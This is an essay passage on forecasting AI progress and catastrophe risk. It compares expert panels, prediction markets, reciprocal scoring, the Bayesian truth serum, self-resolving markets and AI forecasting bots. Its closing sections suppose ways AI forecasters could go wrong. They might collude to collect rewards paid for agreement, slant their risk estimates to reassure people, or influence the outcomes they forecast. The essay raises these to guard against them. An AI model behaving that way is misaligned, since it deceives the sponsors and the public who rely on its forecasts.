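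The experts also gave a 25% chance that agreement on AGI would come by 2039, assuming it came before 2100. Multiplying this by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20%, though the result is approximate because the figures are medians. Around the same time, Kalshi's traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030.

Much of this gap probably comes from the wording. A company can announce AGI whenever it likes. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. A government planning for mass unemployment would learn more from the panel's question, even if the traders are better forecasters.

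But the panel's question also depends on opinion, since it settles on whether most panelists agree that AGI exists. Such questions can be confusing. One from 2025 asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best described what had happened. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. The two are different, because if everyone were sure that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

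Surveys can cover questions that contracts can't. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Governments want estimates of low probabilities like these, which markets distort. But an expert who writes 0.08% when she could as easily have written 0.8% loses nothing, and the outcome of a single century won't show which figure was better.

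One early result suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

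Poor wording can spoil a panel's questions as easily as a market's. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### What happened to the forecasts of 2022

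In 2022, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests, and AI did better than nearly everyone expected.

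| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results are closer to one surprise than four, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. They are still worrying for anyone who relies on superforecasters to predict AI progress. Their record of forecasting elections and wars seems to have helped little, and may have made them too confident that change would be slow. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that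 nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The institute found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and how worried they were about extinction. It had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. Without that link, a sponsor can't yet use short-run scores to choose between a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at 20%.

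### Paying people to predict each other

If nobody can score a forecast against the outcome, a sponsor can score it against other people's forecasts. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of doing this. One of the simplest is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that will never settle or will settle too late. The sponsor divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

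Suppose the payment is

$100 − (r − m)²

where r is her forecast and m is the other team's median, both in percentage points. Her best forecast is whatever she expects m to be. If Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and expects the other team to say 10%, she does best by being honest. If she is sure they will say 4%, she earns $64 by reporting 10% and $100 by reporting 4%.

So the method works only if she expects the other team to reach the same conclusion she did. She might, if she thinks they are capable, honest and working hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the natural one for them to converge on.

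Forecasters can also coordinate on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 500 million after careful modeling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. In each case, nobody can do better by changing her answer alone. Only the careful answer remains if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if hard work would lead them all to the same answer.

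Private information is another difficulty for reciprocal scoring. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in a language that few people read. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so she can safely use what she has learned. That reasoning is reasonable for published articles, but an engineer who has seen an unpublished result at an AI laboratory can be nearly certain that the other team hasn't. Reciprocal scoring would reward her for ignoring the result, which a market would reward her for revealing through her trades.

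Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each person to a group offered prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the superforecasters were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

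Lehmann points out that this tested only half of the idea. In the full method, each team tries to match the other. In this test, the superforecasters were trying to predict reality, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to do the same.

A second study asked two real teams, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters, to estimate how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because the method rewards agreement. The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. In August 2020, their combined median for the year was 280,000, while the reported total was just under 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

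Afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity. I would worry most about using it where a well-known estimate already exists. The institute publishes its panel's medians, so a forecaster who had to guess another team's view of AI risk could look up the last survey instead of researching the question herself.

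### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to stop people from simply giving the popular answer. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The payment for giving an answer is

b ln(actual share / typical predicted share)

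where b sets the size of the payment and the typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a sponsor asks a large group of researchers whether AI will do all the work of a human researcher before 2035. If the evidence is strong, 60% of them privately lean toward yes. If it is weak, 20% do. Beforehand, everyone thinks the two cases equally likely. A researcher who leans toward yes takes this as a sign that the evidence is strong, so she expects half of the group to agree with her. A researcher who leans toward no expects only a third to say yes. If they all answer honestly and b is $100, the payments are:

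| Evidence | Share who say yes | Typical predicted share | Payment for yes | Payment for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 43% | $34 | −$34 |
| Weak | 20% | 36% | −$59 | $24 |

Both researchers expect to do better by telling the truth. The one who leans toward yes puts a 75% chance on strong evidence, and she expects to gain $11 by saying yes and to lose $19 by saying no. The one who leans toward no expects to gain $5 by saying no and to lose $28 by saying yes. A minority view can also pay well, because if 30% of people say yes when everyone predicted 20%, each person who said yes gets $41.

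This depends on everyone starting with the same beliefs and drawing the same conclusions from the same evidence, which people who follow AI clearly don't do. Suppose Ana thinks human-level AI is far off, but knows from conferences that more researchers expect it soon than most people realize. She earns more by saying it will come soon, because the serum rewards answers that are surprisingly common. It can therefore reward a fashionable mistake. The serum also needs a large group, and it produces a choice from a list, while most sponsors would want a probability.

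Most of the experiments don't test these payments. The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually just tell people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that the claim may be false, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions are true.

Hearing the claim does make people more honest. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, but those who also heard the claim said 47%. In another experiment, participants saw their scores without hearing the claim, and gradually stopped saying that they recognized made-up names. This is better evidence that the serum itself works. But being honest about whether you recognize a name is much easier than forecasting. When researchers used the method to predict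 American football results, even the participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

### Markets that settle on their own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current probability and change it if they wish. After each trade, the market closes with a small fixed chance. The last few traders get a flat fee, and the sponsor pays everyone else as if the final probability were the truth. A trader who moved the probability from p to p′ receives

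b [f ln(p′ / p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p))]

where f is the final probability. This is the LMSR with one change, which is that a YES contract pays f dollars instead of a dollar or nothing.

Say b is $1,000 and Ana moves the probability from 50% to 60%. She gains $61 if the market closes at 70% and loses $20 if it closes back at 50%. She might have her money within a week, even if the question is about 2100, so it isn't locked up for decades. She can also bet on extinction, because she can collect any winnings before it happens.

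Ana might try to mislead the people who trade after her, and the flat fee is meant to prevent this. With enough well-informed traders between her and the end, her report will have little effect on the final probability, and her best guess of that probability is her own honest belief. If the sponsor wants about 20 scored traders and 10 on a flat fee, the market should have a 1 in 30 chance of closing after each trade. Each trader then has a 29% chance of getting only the flat fee.

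Whether ten traders are enough depends on how much each one knows. Suppose each has a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time. If at least 45 people trade after Ana, the paper's formula guarantees that the final probability she should expect is within one percentage point of her own belief. If the clues point the right way only 55% of the time, the guarantee requires 461 people. The guarantee is cautious, so fewer might be enough in practice, but the number required rises as evidence gets weaker, and questions about AI in the distant future have both weak evidence and few traders.

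The clues also have to be separate, meaning related only through the truth. If 461 traders have all read the same three essays, the last one knows hardly more than the first. The proof also assumes that traders don't mind risk, share the same starting beliefs and know this about each other. Honesty is then one stable way to behave, but there are others, such as everyone repeating the opening probability. In that case nobody earns anything, but nobody would gain by trading.

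An outcome ties an ordinary market to reality, at least loosely. Here there is no outcome to do that, so traders who expect everyone to settle on 90% have good reason to go to 90%, whatever they believe. A chain of short contracts has a similar weakness, but its last contract depends on the event.

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. The closest thing to an experiment that Lehmann describes happened by accident. Researchers ran markets on whether psychology experiments would replicate, but the replications took so long that the researchers settled the markets at their final prices. Those prices had correctly predicted 75% of the results, and no trader objected. But the traders had expected an ordinary market, so this doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had known how it would be settled.

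Experiments with simpler methods have had mixed results. In one game, people who earned money by matching each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and they told the truth less often than people on a flat fee. In another, participants could do extra unpaid work to get a clue about which of two boxes was the right one. People betting on which box was right did the most work, people whose pay depended on others' choices did less, and people on a flat fee did the least. So even without an outcome to score against, paying people based on each other's answers can make them work harder, as long as they don't find an easier way to agree. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too thin to recommend any of these methods for practical use.

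### AI forecasters catch up

A sponsor can now also ask an AI for a forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

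Bots have also done well against the wider public. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, Preseen's AI came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

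The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's own test, although the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for it in 2024. All of this evidence comes from questions that settle within months. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring comparison, for example, all settled between January and May. The superforecasters also had excellent records on short-term questions, but they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025.

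### Could cheap AI traders make a subsidy go further?

In an LMSR market, the subsidy has to be large enough to pay for research. The earlier $500 study needed a b of about $25,000. If an AI could do the same study for $5, b would need to be only about $250, and the sponsor could lose at most about $170. A foundation could then subsidize a hundred markets with the money it previously needed for one.

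The saving is real for questions that settle soon, which would otherwise attract nobody because the reward is too small. AI traders may already be pursuing these small rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays claims by founders of AI forecasting companies that their systems make money on Kalshi and Polymarket, though the founders have a commercial interest in saying so.

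For distant questions, cheap research removes only one of the obstacles. In the earlier four-year market, the b needed to pay for the study falls from about $1.5 million to $15,000. But the AI's owner could put the money in Treasury bills instead, so the AI would stop buying at 51.3 cents, as Ana did. The sponsor would still have to pay interest on the traders' stakes to get a price near 60 cents.

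Competition among AIs could waste part of the subsidy as well. If twenty bots read the same announcement, the fastest collects the reward for moving the price and the other nineteen add nothing. An AI might be more useful as the market maker. Unlike a fixed formula, it could read the news and change its quotes before anyone traded on it. It would still lose money to a laboratory's employees, but the sponsor would then be paying for information that no AI could find by reading.

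If AIs do all the trading, it isn't obvious why a sponsor needs a market. Asking ten models for a probability costs very little and locks up no money. In Maresca's experiment, where copies of one model traded with each other, the average of their first estimates would have been more accurate than the final price. The best argument for keeping the market is that anyone can enter it. Someone who builds a better forecaster can profit from it without persuading the sponsor first, and a human with information the models lack can bet against them.

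### Shared errors and a stake in the answer

Averaging forecasts works well when forecasters make different mistakes. If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is off by about 1 point. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average is off by about 8 points, and adding 1,000 more forecasters hardly helps.

AI forecasters may well have highly correlated errors, because many run on the same few models and those models learned from much the same text. The Metaculus results show that adding more bots doesn't help by itself. The team of the ten best bots tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. Weak bots probably account for much of that gap, so it doesn't measure how much the good bots' errors overlap. Nobody will be able to measure that overlap on questions about AI in the 2030s until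 some of those questions settle.

Bots can also copy each other through the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the forecasts of an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the problem would be serious in a thin market, where an enthusiast with $100 might push a contract up by 10 cents. If several bots treated the new price as new information and raised their estimates, the price would stay up, and it would look to a visitor as if many independent forecasters agreed.

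Methods that pay for agreement would be affected even more. Reciprocal scoring relies on keeping two teams apart, but two copies of a model don't need to communicate to give the same answer. They could earn nearly the full reward on every question, whether or not they were right. A sponsor would at least have to use models from different developers, but even those might share misconceptions.

AI forecasters also may not be neutral on questions about AI. A company trains its models to talk about the company, its competitors and the dangers of AI in particular ways. A model that has learned to sound reassuring about AI risk might give low probabilities of disaster for that reason alone, and a good record of forecasting elections would not reveal this bias. An AI agent working inside an AI lab might also influence the outcome it is forecasting, as an employee who schedules releases could.

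Human experts have similar conflicts, since many work for AI companies or for groups that want to regulate those companies. A sponsor can cheaply check models for some kinds of bias, though. It could ask several companies' models the same few hundred questions about each other's release dates, test scores and accidents, wait a few months, and see whether each model's forecasts favored its own maker. The results would provide little evidence about the models' forecasts of a catastrophe, which no such test can score.
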